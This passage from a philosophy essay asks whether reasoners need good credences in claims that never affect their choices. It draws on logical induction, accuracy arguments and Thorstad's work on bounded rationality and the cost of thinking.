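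But this is a stronger reason to be able to form a good credence when a question comes up than to have one ready. Suppose there are a million claims, each with a one in a million chance of ever affecting a choice. If a claim does affect a choice, a bad credence in it will cost $10, and replacing a bad credence with a good one takes a cent's worth of thought. Thinking about all million claims now costs $10,000 and saves $10 on average. Waiting until a claim matters costs about a cent on average and saves the same amount.

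Waiting is worse when there will be no time to think later. A chess player learns openings at home because the clock will be running during the game. But she chooses which openings to learn by how likely her opponents are to play them, so uncertainty about the future doesn't give her a reason to attend to every claim equally.

### Whether unused credences support the ones we use

A mistaken credence on which no choice directly depends might still lead to a bad choice, because other credences can depend on it. Suppose someone has to bet on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd. If she calculates her credence by adding her credences in the unprovable sentences A and B, she will get 0.5, even if a proof has shown that the digit is odd and the right credence is 1. Her credences in A and B will then have led her to make a bad bet.

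In that case her credences in A and B were in use, because her choice depended on them. If she had looked up the digit instead, they wouldn't have mattered. So a credence is in use whenever the person's reasoning relies on it to support another credence that affects a choice. The argument shows that fewer credences are unused than it seemed, but it gives no reason to care about the ones that are.

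A better version of the argument concerns methods. The same habit may lead Boris to expect a 9 and to expect his nightly program to crash, and it could be easier to notice in the digits. People also practise on questions that don't matter to them. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, each trader has a budget, and past gains let it place larger orders. A trader that has done well on digits nobody needs can therefore have more influence on the prices people rely on.

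This is a good reason to work on some unused credences, but not all of them. Practice helps most when the answers are available, so the early digits of pi are better to practise on than the 10^100th. With A and B, a reasoner can learn that its credences should add up to 1, but it will never learn whether it divided the total well. People also do not have to practise on everything, since a few hundred digits would be enough to reveal Boris's habit.

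### Accuracy where nobody will pay

Appealing to accuracy works better for the two unprovable sentences than any appeal to money. Once a proof has shown that exactly one of them is true, credences of 0.2 in A and 0.3 in B have an inaccuracy of 0.73 if A is true and 0.53 if B is true. Credences of 0.45 in A and 0.55 in B have an inaccuracy of 0.605 if A is true and 0.405 if B is true. The second pair is less inaccurate by 0.125 in both cases, and the reasoner can know this even though it will never find out which sentence is true.

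The comparison assumes that one of the two cases is actual. That is easy to accept for the consistency of Peano arithmetic, because either there is a proof of a contradiction or there isn't. It is harder to accept for the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets which standard set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute, and some philosophers deny that there is a fact of the matter about it. If they are right, a pair of credences that does better than another in every plausible world is not always closer to the truth.

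Accuracy also doesn't settle how many opinions to have. Someone with no credence in A or B makes no error about either, so if she only wants to avoid error, she has no reason to form one. If she wants to believe truths, she has a reason, but she has the same sort of reason for each of infinitely many sentences. We can't rank methods by adding up their inaccuracy over all sentences, because the total will usually be infinite. For example, filling every empty cell of the spreadsheet with 1/2 instead of 0 would reduce the combined inaccuracy for each sentence and its negation from 1 to 0.5, but the total would still be infinite.

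We could give more weight to sentences that interest us. A logician may want to be right about the consistency of Peano arithmetic out of curiosity, even if no choice depends on it, and surely she has a better reason to think about that than about the 10^100th digit. This would explain why some credences that no choice depends on still matter. But the weights come from her interests, and she can value accuracy for its own sake while having no interest in most sentences.

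### What thinking costs

The main objection to demanding good credences everywhere is that thinking takes time and effort. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that it may be irrational to do a calculation within our abilities if it takes resources away from other inquiries and activities, just as it may be irrational for someone who could walk from Oxford to London to do so instead of taking the train, given the time and energy required.

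Checking for even simple kinds of coherence takes considerable work. A person with 10,000 credences has almost 50 million pairs to check for conflicts. At one second per pair, she would need about 19 months, working nonstop. She would still miss conflicts that involve three credences at once, such as those of the woman at the races. If she never uses the credences, this work would not improve any of her choices.

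Thorstad argues that it is often rational to use heuristics, simple methods that ignore some of the evidence or skip some inferences. More effort usually brings more accuracy, but often not enough to justify the effort, and sometimes a simple rule predicts better because it is less likely to fit noise in the data. Heuristics occasionally make people incoherent. Thorstad supports what he calls vindicatory epistemology, the attempt to show that many such cases of incoherence result from deliberation that was rational given the person's limits.

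This leaves two possible verdicts on Clara's credences of 0.7 and 0.6, if a sensible quick method produced them. One is that credences are rational if the method that produced them is, so hers are rational. The other is that hers are still irrational, but that stressing this is misleading when she could have avoided them only by using a wasteful method. Thorstad adopts the second, weaker view for the sake of argument and leaves room for the first. On either view, Clara did nothing wrong in how she reasoned.

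Thorstad's approach resembles the logical induction criterion in one respect. He thinks a method should be judged by how it performs on a range of similar problems, because a single result may be luck. But he also holds that a method is rational relative to an environment, so failures outside the conditions in which people propose to use it don't count against it. Under the criterion, failures on any pattern that an efficient trader can find do count. If Boris had a method that worked well whenever he had to act and went wrong only on remote digits of pi, it would be a rational heuristic by Thorstad's standard but exploitable under the criterion.

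Jennifer Carr objects that a standard that takes the effort of reasoning into account might be arbitrary. She argues that people with limited minds have to cut a long list of good rules for forming beliefs down to a short one, and that there may be several equally good ways to do this, so only convention would favour one of them. Thorstad replies that the problem comes from a particular theory of why we evaluate beliefs, not from taking limits into account. A theory of bounded rationality can tell people to promote accuracy, be as coherent as they can, or think in whatever way has the best results overall.

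This reply seems right, but the choice of aim matters a great deal for unused credences. If people should think in whatever way has the best results, and only practical results count, they should leave their unused credences alone. If they should be as accurate or as coherent as they can, correcting an unused credence is worth something, but they have to weigh it against every other correction they could make in the same time, and they would do better to start with the mistakes that are quick to find.

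### Thinking about the right things

Garrabrant and colleagues recognise the problem. They list "decision rationality" among the aims proposed for a theory of logical uncertainty, and trace it to Savage's request for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. A method with this property can concentrate on the claims that matter to a decision and reason about them as efficiently as its computing resources allow, using only as much computation as it needs to make the right choice clear.

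Suppose the owner of a program like Boris's can pay 30 cents tonight for a check that would prevent a crash costing $1. The check is worth buying only if her credence in a crash is above 0.3. If a few minutes' thought lowers that credence to about 0.1, and she can see that more thought is very unlikely to raise it back above 0.3, she should stop, because she would make the same choice whether the best estimate is 0.10 or 0.12. She also shouldn't spend any of those minutes on the digits of pi, which have no bearing on her choice.

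Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm, which they describe as purely inductive, does not achieve this. The owner of the program cannot make it put her question first. Her sentence gets a price when traders place orders for it, and the order in which traders join the market does not depend on what she needs to know by tonight. The theory of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer starts instead from choices. It tests an agent's estimates only on the options the agent faces, so it places no constraints on unused credences.

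This is a serious limitation of the algorithm, but the criterion itself doesn't require anyone to waste effort. Garber's coherence condition applies to all the credences in a person's language at once, so a larger language gives her more to check. The criterion, by contrast, never requires her to correct a particular credence by a particular date. She could think only about claims that affect her choices and leave her other credences incoherent until she died without violating it. Even an agent that lived forever could attend to unused claims as slowly as it liked, because the theory doesn't specify how long a day lasts.

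The objection that coherence takes too much effort is therefore much stronger against coherence everywhere than against the criterion. But the criterion avoids the objection only because it requires nothing of us within a lifetime, so it can't be the reason to correct a credence we never use. If a mathematician has credences of 0.2 and 0.3 in A and B and has just seen a proof that one of them is true, she can raise them in a few seconds and be closer to the truth whichever it is. That is reason enough to raise them, even if no choice ever depends on them, but she would be foolish to spend the afternoon searching her other opinions for similar pairs.
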